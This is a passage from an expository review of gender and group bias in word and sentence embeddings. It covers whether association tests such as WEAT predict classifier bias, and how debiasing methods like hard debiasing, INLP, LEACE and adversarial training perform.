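Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, in *Mind the Gap*, studied this method with German job titles, most of which have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Autor" (male author) and "Autorin" (female author). German statisticians sort people's descriptions of their jobs into 1,286 official categories, and an embedding model can suggest the five nearest to each description. The researchers started with 276 answers to a 2019 survey and, after removing repeats, had 39 pairs of titles that differed only in grammatical gender.

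One study tested five embedding models, each with seven ways of describing the official categories. Depending on the model and description used, 54% to 82% of the pairs of masculine and feminine job titles got different lists of suggestions. In one case, "Autor" and "Autorin", the German words for a male and a female author, shared a first suggestion but differed in three of the five suggestions. The masculine form brought up composer and publishing manager, while the feminine form brought up editor and notary.

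These percentages overstate the practical problem, because a pair counts as different if even one of the five suggestions changes. The study also doesn't test whether a harmless change, such as a spelling variant, would alter the lists nearly as often.

The more important measure is how often the list includes the category that professional coders had chosen. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best, averaging about 62%, and it usually did better with feminine titles. Its largest gap was 18 percentage points (72% for feminine titles and 54% for masculine ones). IBM's model was mostly balanced, but in one setting it favoured masculine titles by 15 points. The gaps for the other three models, from Alibaba, Google and the MiniLM family, were below 10 points and changed direction between settings.

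The 18-point gap amounts to only seven titles out of 39 pairs, and it was the largest in 35 combinations of models and settings. The two forms of each title also came from different people, who may not have done quite the same work. The study is good evidence that a grammatical ending can change the suggestions, but much weaker evidence that any of these models is less accurate for men or for women.

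## Whether bias scores for embeddings predict bias in classifiers

To measure bias in a classifier, a developer has to train it, then find labelled test examples that also record which group each text concerns. An association test such as WEAT needs only the embedding and a few word lists, so researchers often use its score instead. They assume that an embedding with a worse score will produce a more biased classifier, and that improving the score will make the classifier fairer.

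Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption that an embedding's bias score predicts bias in classifiers built on it. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, but they knew of no study that had confirmed the assumption. WEAT's inventors wanted to show that ordinary text contains human-like associations, a goal that doesn't require the score to predict how a program built on the embedding will behave.

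### Making embeddings more and less biased

The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on English and Spanish text, then made less stereotyped and more stereotyped versions of them. For each version, they calculated the WEAT effect size, trained a complete system with the embedding as its fixed input, and measured the system's bias. If WEAT scores predicted the system's bias, the two measures would rise and fall together.

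They changed the embeddings in two ways. First, they removed up to 5% of the text before training. Removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, while removing sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Second, they adjusted the vectors of a finished embedding with an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which can move "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or do the reverse.

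Some of the English systems performed coreference resolution, which means identifying the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a collection in which a system must match a pronoun with one of two occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. "She" would also refer to the physician, but a biased system may choose the secretary instead.

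The other English systems detected hate speech. The researchers labelled 10,000 test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. The Spanish systems detected hate speech against women and migrants.

The researchers measured each system's bias as a gap in precision and a gap in recall. Suppose a detector flags 80 tweets about women, of which 60 are hateful, and misses another 40 hateful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of hateful tweets that it flags, is 60/100, or 60%. If recall for tweets about men were 70%, the recall gap would be 10 percentage points. For coreference, the gap is between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. (The paper's appendix defines the precision measure with a formula for the false positive rate, but the results are gaps in precision.)

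### No correlation that held throughout

Across hundreds of trained systems, no correlation between WEAT and the gap in either precision or recall held for every task, language and type of embedding. Coreference resolution with word2vec came closest, with a significant, moderate correlation for both gaps. A link is most likely in this task because WEAT and WinoBias both use common career words. Moving female words closer to certain careers in the embedding directly helps a system connect "she" with a physician.

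Even on this task, fastText showed no significant correlation. FastText builds a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of the word, so "childish" shares some fragment vectors with "child" and with every other word that contains the same letter sequences. Changing one word's vector therefore changes others in ways that are hard to predict. Modern encoders also split words into fragments, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspected that results for these encoders might be even less orderly.

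In English hate-speech detection, the combined results showed no relationship between WEAT scores and classifier bias, but the trend in recall depended on how the researchers had changed the score. A higher score went with higher recall for tweets about men, relative to tweets about women, when they adjusted the vectors after training, and with lower relative recall for tweets about men when they changed the training text.

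The direction of the gap also differed between the unmodified embeddings. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech about men than for hate speech about women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower.

In Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation for gender. For migrants, the only positive correlation was for recall, with fastText and altered training text, and the researchers attributed it to noise. The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points and good word lists were harder to make. In an existing translation of WEAT, almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the researchers had to write new lists.

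### Testing the same bias with both measures

A missing correlation could mean that the two measures test different things. The English WEAT lists covered careers and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. An association between men and algebra, for example, would not obviously affect how well a program detects abuse of women.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with word lists that matched the test data. For WinoBias, Katô and Miyao used the dataset's stereotyped occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words that were especially typical of hateful tweets, harmless tweets and each group's tweets. They also tested for racial bias by comparing tweets in white-sounding and African American-sounding English. They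 generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias.

The table shows the rank correlation between the WEAT effect size and the gap in F1, a score that combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The last column gives the range for the three standard WEAT lists on each topic.

| Task | Embedding | Matched lists | Standard lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, meaning alone gives the answer | word2vec | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
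| Coreference, meaning alone gives the answer | fastText | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| Coreference, grammar also helps | word2vec | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 |
| Coreference, grammar also helps | fastText | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | fastText | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.23 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

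With matched lists, WEAT predicted the coreference results well, even for fastText. With the standard lists, it predicted nothing.

However, the experiment's design favours a strong correlation. Katô and Miyao used expanded versions of the matched lists to modify the embeddings, so they moved the same words that WinoBias tests. Their result shows that pulling "secretary" towards "he" changes how a system interprets "he", but not that the score would correctly rank embeddings that different companies had trained on different text. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee a fair system, since the F1 gap on WinoBias was still about 0.1 when WEAT was 0.

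For hate speech, F1 may hide part of the effect. If an embedding places words typical of African American English near hateful words, a detector will probably flag more tweets in that dialect. It will flag more harmless tweets, which lowers precision, but miss fewer hateful ones, which raises recall, so F1 may hardly change. With matched lists, all eight correlations for precision and recall had the expected sign, but they were weak, from 0.09 to 0.33 in size, and only the largest was significant.

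Katô and Miyao suggest that the two measures differ more fundamentally here. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to use context, which WEAT ignores. In WinoBias, a system has to link a pronoun with an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures. Katô and Miyao also tried RNSB, which trains a small classifier. It is more like a real application than WEAT, but its correlations with WinoBias were only moderate, from 0.56 to 0.67.

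### Text about a group and text by its members

WinoBias measures errors in sentences about women and men. A developer may also want to know whether a program works equally well for the women and men who use it. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that how equally a program works for them can be unrelated to an embedding's stereotypes.

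They imagine a population in four regions. Southerners use "northern" as a negative word, while northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier trained on everyone's writing will associate "northern" with negativity, which is a bias against northerners. But removing the association makes the classifier less accurate for southerners and no more accurate for northerners.

Cabello and colleagues then tested 13 language models. They used three measures of how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" with 60 occupations, and a fill-in-the-blank test to compare its guesses with men's and women's answers. The association scores did not predict how much better a model matched one group's answers than the other's. One version of RoBERTa had one of the strongest associations by one measure but matched both groups' answers almost equally well.

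This evidence is limited because there were only 13 models and the paper gives the signs of the correlations but not their sizes. Stereotypes about occupations may also have little to do with completing everyday sentences, the same kind of mismatch that Katô and Miyao criticised.

The association measures did not even agree with one another. For one large version of BERT, one measure showed a lean towards women and another a lean towards men. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found the same problem in a wider survey of bias measures for language models. They found that results depended heavily on the sentence templates, word lists and choice of vectors, and they recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing the downstream task instead.

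### When training changes the encoder

The word2vec and fastText experiments used frozen embeddings, so training adjusted the rest of the system but did not change the vectors. Developers often fine-tune models such as BERT instead, which adjusts the encoder along with the classifier and so changes the vectors too.

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that social biases from pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, and separately to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

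For occupations, they measured the pre-trained model's bias by how strongly it preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". They measured the classifier's bias by the ratio of its true positive rates for biographies that used "she" and "he". For toxicity, they measured the pre-trained model's bias by how negative its words were when it completed sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims, and the classifier's bias by how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned those groups.

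At first, the two kinds of bias were correlated, at 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across 50 identity terms. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had compared different versions of an embedding, whereas these correlations are across occupations or groups within a single model. They could arise because the pre-training text and the labelled examples contain the same stereotypes. To test this, Steed and colleagues added random noise to the pre-trained model, applied a debiasing method to it, or skipped pre-training.

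In the occupation task, these changes made little difference. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even a model with no pre-training, which must have learned its bias from the biographies, had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

A statistical comparison also suggested that the classifiers' bias came more from the labelled data than from the pre-trained model. When the share of biographies with "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of true positive rates was 6.5% higher. A reduction in the pre-trained model's bias as large as the one debiasing had produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The pre-trained model mattered more for toxicity than for occupations. An increase of one standard deviation in its negativity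 towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false positives, while a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the labelled data was associated with 6.3% more.

Bias can also pass from pre-training into a classifier and persist after changes to the labelled data. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned the identity terms from that data, fine-tuned RoBERTa still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Its pattern of false positives across the terms had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern before the deletion. For a model without pre-training, the correlation was only 0.09, because it had nowhere else to learn the pattern.

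Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with BERT and also found that the labelled data explained more of the bias than the pre-trained model did. Like Steed and colleagues, they found that balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation did not help.

Baksi and colleagues had more success when they took the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's vectors and deleted them from the biographies. This reduced the bias in every occupation. Choosing the words by their position along a gender direction in word2vec worked about as well. However, the improvement doesn't show whether BERT learned to associate these words with occupations in pre-training or from the biographies.

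### A correction that survived retraining

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a different kind of correction to an encoder could last through later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while training it not to rely on group words, or not to encode a writer's dialect or a person's gender. They then discarded the classifier layer and fine-tuned the encoder on a second dataset without further correction.

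The table compares this method with fine-tuning on the second dataset alone, and with using both datasets without correction. The first two rows show how far false positive rates for different group words differ from the overall rate, so lower is better. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Second dataset and measure | Second dataset only | Both, no correction | Both, with correction |
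|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts, uneven false positives | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Stormfront posts, uneven false positives | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Tweets in African American English, accepted as harmless | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Coreference, F1 gap on WinoBias | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The correction helped in all four cases compared with using both datasets without it. But in the two hate-speech cases, most of the improvement came from the extra dataset. In coreference resolution, the extra dataset increased the bias, and the correction reversed only part of that increase. The hate-speech results also varied a lot between training runs. Correcting several biases at once was less reliable, and one combination of datasets did not reduce bias against the groups named in hate-speech tests.

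To find the reason, Jin and colleagues tracked how much group words influenced the hate-speech classifier. Their correction reduced both that influence and the gradient, which determines how strongly further training would change the influence. Fine-tuning on the second dataset therefore restored little of the bias. The debiasing method Steed and colleagues used removes a direction from the vectors but doesn't train the model to make decisions differently, which may be why its effect disappeared.

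### How frozen and retrained embeddings differ

People often use "gay" as an insult online, so an embedding may place the word near insults. If the embedding is frozen, a classifier trained to catch insults will then also tend to flag harmless comments about gay people. Fine-tuning can move the vector for "gay" away from the insults if the labelled examples include enough harmless comments with the word. Without them, training does little to correct the vector. This could explain why RoBERTa still flagged "gay" after Steed and colleagues had deleted the comments that mentioned it from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on biased examples can also add a bias that the pre-trained vectors lacked.

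Jin and colleagues tried freezing the encoder after a correction to preserve it, but this reduced bias on only one of three datasets. For Gab posts, the measure of uneven false positives fell from 12.2 to 7.8. For Stormfront posts it rose from 6.9 to 8.2, and the share of tweets in African American English that the classifier accepted as harmless fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Freezing also made all three classifiers less accurate overall. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less flexible and so more likely to pick up simple but misleading cues.

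A frozen encoder's bias score can also fail to predict the bias of the finished system. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied CLIP, a type of model that produces comparable embeddings for images and captions. They chose ten versions with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about images and write captions. They kept CLIP and the language model frozen and trained only a small network that converted CLIP's vectors into a form the language model could use.

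The researchers calculated 28 rank correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished systems, using various measures of bias related to characteristics such as gender and skin tone. The strongest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. With ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so there could still be a moderate link.

Ramos and colleagues think the small network may have removed many of the differences between the models, because it had to fit all of them to the same language model. When they compared how the models arranged the same images, the average similarity rose from 0.940 for CLIP's own vectors to 0.994 for the converted ones. This fits their explanation, although similar arrangements don't prove that the biases became similar too.

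The bias score for CLIP also depended on which images the researchers used. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole dataset had the highest gender bias on images with guitars. A score from a general collection of images could therefore mislead a developer whose application handles a narrower range of images.

Many language models now perform new tasks from a written prompt, without retraining. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same measures before and after prompting and finds that biases from pre-training can carry over. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) similarly summarizes earlier research as finding weak or negligible links under fine-tuning and stronger ones under prompting. These studies concern models that generate text, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers built on embeddings.

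### Choosing an embedding for an application

Bias can pass from an embedding into a classifier, but a developer can't tell from the embedding's bias score how large the effect will be in a particular application or which group it will disadvantage. In the hate-speech experiments, the direction of the effect depended on details such as whether the embedding came from word2vec or fastText.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think a developer can either search for a combination of word lists, embedding and debiasing method for which the bias score predicts bias in the task at hand, or build the application and test it directly. They think the second option may be no more work. Both require test data that records which groups the texts concern, and very few datasets do. They still consider WEAT a good tool for studying bias in human writing, where researchers want to measure the associations themselves.

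## Why removing the bias from an embedding leaves much of it behind

Developers can try to remove stereotypes from an embedding before building anything on it. Most debiasing methods do this by changing the vectors until some measure of bias falls. But the measure usually captures only part of the bias in the embedding, and a classifier can still use the rest.

### Hard debiasing

The best-known method is hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for word embeddings that someone has already trained. It begins with the gender direction, g, estimated from pairs such as "she" and "he" as described earlier. The next step, neutralising, removes the part of each gender-neutral word's vector that lies along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

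new w = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The last step, equalising, adjusts pairs that should differ only in gender. It gives both words the same vector apart from gender, namely the average of their two vectors with the part along g removed. If ν is that average, the new vectors are:

new she = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

new he = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Suppose, in an invented example, that each word vector has three numbers and g = (1, 0, 0), so a positive first number means female. Let nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0), she = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he". Neutralising changes "nurse" to (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling makes it (0, 1, 0). Its similarity is now 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he", because the two pronouns also differ in their second number. Equalising fixes this by giving both pronouns a second number of 0.7, so she = (0.71,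 0.7, 0) and he = (−0.71, 0.7, 0). "Nurse" then has a similarity of 0.7 with each.

To decide which words to neutralise, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions. They then trained a classifier on this list to find others, which gave 6,449 gender-specific words out of 3 million. They treated the rest as neutral.

After debiasing, the share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and the embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by no more than 0.4 points. "Receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations most strongly associated with softball rather than football, but "bookkeeper", one of the occupations most closely linked to women in the original embedding, still was.

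Another approach is to train a new embedding that keeps gender separate from the start, as Zhao and colleagues did with gender-neutral GloVe in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018). Training pushes male and female words apart in the last number of each vector and keeps the other numbers of neutral words at right angles to the gender direction. A developer can then drop the last number. Zhao and colleagues reported 35% less bias than in ordinary GloVe. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out that this method requires training a new embedding, so it can't repair an existing one.

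### Words that still cluster by gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether they could still recover a word's original gender lean after either method. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and measured each remaining word's lean by its position along the line between "he" and "she" in the ordinary embedding.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) first took the 500 words that originally leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using the gender labels. They also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and had it predict the lean of the other 4,000. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. Finally, they counted the originally male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that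 number with the word's own original lean.

| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

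They also repeated three of Caliskan and colleagues' association tests, using first names to represent women and men. In both debiased embeddings, women's and men's names still differed significantly in their associations with career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words. The weakest result was for science versus arts after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

The information survives because removing one direction hardly changes how close most words are to each other. For two vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity splits into two parts:

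w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + the similarity from all other directions

Neutralising removes only the part of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction, then rescales the vectors slightly. If each word has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, this part is just 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For two typical occupations in the news embedding, each with a cosine of about 0.08, it is less than 0.01.

In the same invented example, let receptionist = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and captain = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Neutralising changes them to (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, 1). The similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist" falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, while its similarity to "captain" rises from −0.36 to 0. All three words are now neutral on the gender direction, but "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". A hiring program trained on biased records could learn to penalise words like "receptionist"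 and then do the same to "nurse", without using any word that states a gender. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more likely source of discrimination than a link between "nurse" and "she".

The clustering test used the most extreme words in the vocabulary, including "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "training camp" on the male side. Even an embedding with no stereotypes would separate words about babies from words about team sports, so these results don't show that 92.5% of the prejudice survived. The result for occupations is more worrying, because no occupation on its own should indicate a gender.

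### The cost in quality

Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, tested hard debiasing at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. They debiased six openly available embeddings for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background in turn. Before and after debiasing, they used each embedding to complete 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to ...", and judged whether each answer was wrong, reflected a stereotype, or both.

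| Embedding | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| spaCy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |
| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |

Debiasing increased the number of both wrong and biased answers from every embedding. Biased answers rose for every characteristic except gender, where they fell from 15 to 14. For disability, they rose from 28 to 78.

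Many of the new errors were the same word repeated. After debiasing, GPT-2 returned "uncle" for every analogy about men and women, and spaCy returned "unemployed" for 10 of the 15 about rich and poor people. Both words were in the pairs that Dwyer and colleagues used to define the directions. Such words probably kept a large component along their direction, while almost all other words lost theirs. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" moves a vector along the gender direction, where few words remain except those in the pairs. The additional biased answers are therefore better evidence that debiasing damaged the embeddings than that it made them more prejudiced.

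The damage may also be greater than a developer would see from correcting gender alone, because Dwyer and colleagues applied the method six times. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one direction and found almost no loss on standard tests. Three of Dwyer and colleagues' six models were also built to process words in context but were tested on isolated words.

The study also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test in a simpler form, predicting each word's original lean from its five nearest neighbours. The predictions were correct for 92% of words for gender in debiased GloVe, and for more than 77% with every other combination of embedding and characteristic. For GPT-2, this doesn't show that stereotypes survived, because its gender direction had little to do with gender to begin with. It placed words such as "excuses" and "excavator" at the female extreme.

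### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for removing gender information that may be spread over many directions. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then removes the direction the classifier used. It repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until new classifiers do little better than chance.

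INLP can remove far more than necessary. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found that linear classifiers could still detect gender in GloVe embeddings after INLP had removed 20 directions, but not after the removal of one carefully chosen direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the average vectors of the two groups, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

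Group averages matter because a linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the group with a lower average loss than a classifier that ignores the embedding and always gives the same answer. The proof covers all convex losses, a class of error measures that includes the one used in logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

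The method named in the title, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W is the whitening transformation described earlier, which makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of each whitened vector that lies along the difference between the groups' averages, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

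The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the averages, so a classifier may do better than chance on new texts. It also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which include most neural networks. Suppose one number in an embedding is −2 or 2 for men and −1 or 1 for women, with each value equally common. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the number no weight. But a classifier that checks whether the number is more than 1.5 away from zero identifies everyone's gender correctly.

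*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, a classifier still recovered gender with 96.3% accuracy from GloVe vectors and 98.6% from the vectors of online biographies. Erasure methods aimed at nonlinear classifiers reduced accuracy on GloVe to between 52% and 54%, close to chance, but they also made the embedding's word similarities match people's ratings less well. The correlation between the two fell from 0.70 to less than 0.60, compared with 0.69 after LEACE.

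*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a newer method on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. After erasure, three types of nonlinear classifier recovered gender with between 54.3% and 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers could still predict occupations from the same vectors 73% to 75% of the time. The gender results are much stronger evidence of erasure than a score along one direction, although a different classifier might find gender information that these three missed. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless its designers know in detail how the data came about.

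### When gender and the label go together

LEACE made an occupation classifier much fairer, but about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared when researchers refitted the classifier to the altered vectors. The experiment used BERT vectors of the same biographies and measured the gap between women's and men's true positive rates, averaged over occupations in a way that gives large gaps extra weight. Before refitting, erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. After refitting, the gap rose to 0.158. This is the more realistic figure, because a developer would normally train a classifier on the vectors it will use.

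*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that may help to explain why much of the bias remains. Suppose a score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. The score treats all nurses alike, but it still carries information about gender, so erasure has to change it. One way is to lower every woman's score by 0.3 and raise every man's by 0.3, which makes both averages 0.5. A female nurse then scores 0.7 and a male nurse 1.3, so the score now reveals every nurse's gender, which it didn't before.

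He and colleagues show that when two groups differ in how often they have a label, an embedding that hides the group overall from linear classifiers must either lose its linear information about the label or reveal the group among people with the same label. They propose removing only the differences between groups within each label. In the example, this would leave the original scores unchanged, because male and female nurses already have the same score. The resulting embedding would still reveal that a nurse is probably a woman, so this approach suits a developer who wants to treat equally qualified people alike, but not one who wants to hide gender altogether.

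The proof applies to any vectors, but He and colleagues ran their experiments on chest X-rays and photographs of faces. The size of the problem in text has yet to be measured.

### Training a network to ignore gender

A developer can also leave the embedding unchanged and train the network that takes it as input to discard gender, a method called adversarial training. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, the July 2026 study of synthetic CVs described earlier, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys gave each network two outputs, one predicting a candidate's suitability score and the other predicting the candidate's gender. They trained the gender output to be more accurate, while training the layers shared by both outputs to make it less accurate. The shared layers therefore had to keep information about suitability and lose information about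 gender.

The table shows the share of the best men each network found minus the share of the best women it found, in percentage points. The best candidates are the 100 with the highest fair scores, and "scrubbed" biographies have no names, pronouns or titles.

| Embedding model | Original text | Original, adversarial | Scrubbed text | Scrubbed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 56.8 | 33.1 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
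| GloVe | 62.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| BERT | 52.6 | 48.6 | 15.0 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa | 54.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| MPNet | 54.5 | 25.1 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 48.6 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 48.8 | 39.1 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 52.7 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 25.2 |

Adversarial training on the original biographies narrowed the gap for all nine embeddings. With RoBERTa, the network found 35 of the 51 best women instead of 18, and still found 44 of the 49 best men. But deleting the gender words left a smaller gap than adversarial training did for every embedding except GloVe.

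When the two were combined, adversarial training narrowed the remaining gap for five embeddings and widened it for four. For two of those four, BERT and all-mpnet-base-v2, the network found slightly more of the best women but many more of the best men. Finding one more or one fewer of these women changes the gap by about two points, so the smaller differences in the last two columns mean little.

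Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tried the simpler method of adding a sentence to the text, using 19 embedding models. For example, he followed "This person's profession is nurse" with a statement that the person's gender is unknown. Models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark tended to have stronger biases but also to respond better to added context. Models generally did well at representing a statement that the person was a woman, but poorly at representing one that the gender was unknown. Stating that the gender is unknown is therefore not a dependable way to correct the bias.

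### When the repair and the test share a definition

A low bias score after debiasing may show only that the method worked as designed. Hard debiasing makes every neutral word equally close to both words in an equalised pair, such as "she" and "he". An association test that uses these pairs will then give every neutral word a score of exactly zero, even if "nurse" is still surrounded by other stereotypically female jobs. Gonen and Goldberg found the remaining associations by using first names instead of equalised pairs.

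The pilot study at the Financial Conduct Authority has this problem too. Dwyer and colleagues used the same word pairs to define each direction and to represent each group in WEAT. In word2vec, the effect size for socioeconomic background and education fell from 1.06 to −0.07 after debiasing, but this drop may overstate how much bias was removed because the test used the words that debiasing had adjusted. The researchers recognised a similar problem with their measure of direct bias, which hard debiasing reduces by design.

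Checking an embedding with a probe can also be circular. He et al. point out that if a developer applies LEACE and then trains a linear probe on the same data, LEACE guarantees that the probe will do no better than chance. That result doesn't show whether gender can still be predicted in new texts or by nonlinear classifiers. A more informative check would use words, texts and types of classifier that were not used to remove the bias, and would test whether gender can be predicted among people with the same label as well as overall.

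### Detectors that need to know the group

Removing group information can also make an embedding less useful for detecting prejudice. "She belongs in the kitchen, not in parliament" repeats an old prejudice about women in politics, while the same sentence with "he" is more likely to be an insult to one man. If debiasing removed gender completely, both sentences would have the same vector, so any classifier using the embedding would give them the same label. The classifier also couldn't identify which group a comment demeaned. A researcher using the embedding to look for gender stereotypes in a chatbot's stories would find none, even if the stories contained them.

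*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) used adversarial training to make a hate-speech detector ignore whether a tweet was in African-American English. The adversary's accuracy at identifying the dialect fell by about 6 to 10 points on one collection of tweets and 2 to 5 points on another. With further training, the detector's own accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers concluded that they couldn't remove all the dialect information without making the detector less accurate. Some of the drop may come from biased labels, which can make a fairer detector look less accurate, as in the admissions experiment.

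For a detector, it may be better to keep information about the group in the embedding and weaken its link with the label. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) tried this by adding copies of the training examples with the gender words swapped, so that "she" and "he" appeared equally often in abusive texts. This significantly reduced two measures of how unevenly the detector's errors fell across gender words, while a hard-debiased word2vec embedding did little on its own. Combining the two methods worked best. In one type of neural network, it cut the two measures by 98% and 89% and reduced performance by 1.5%.

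## Measuring bias in a body of text with word embeddings

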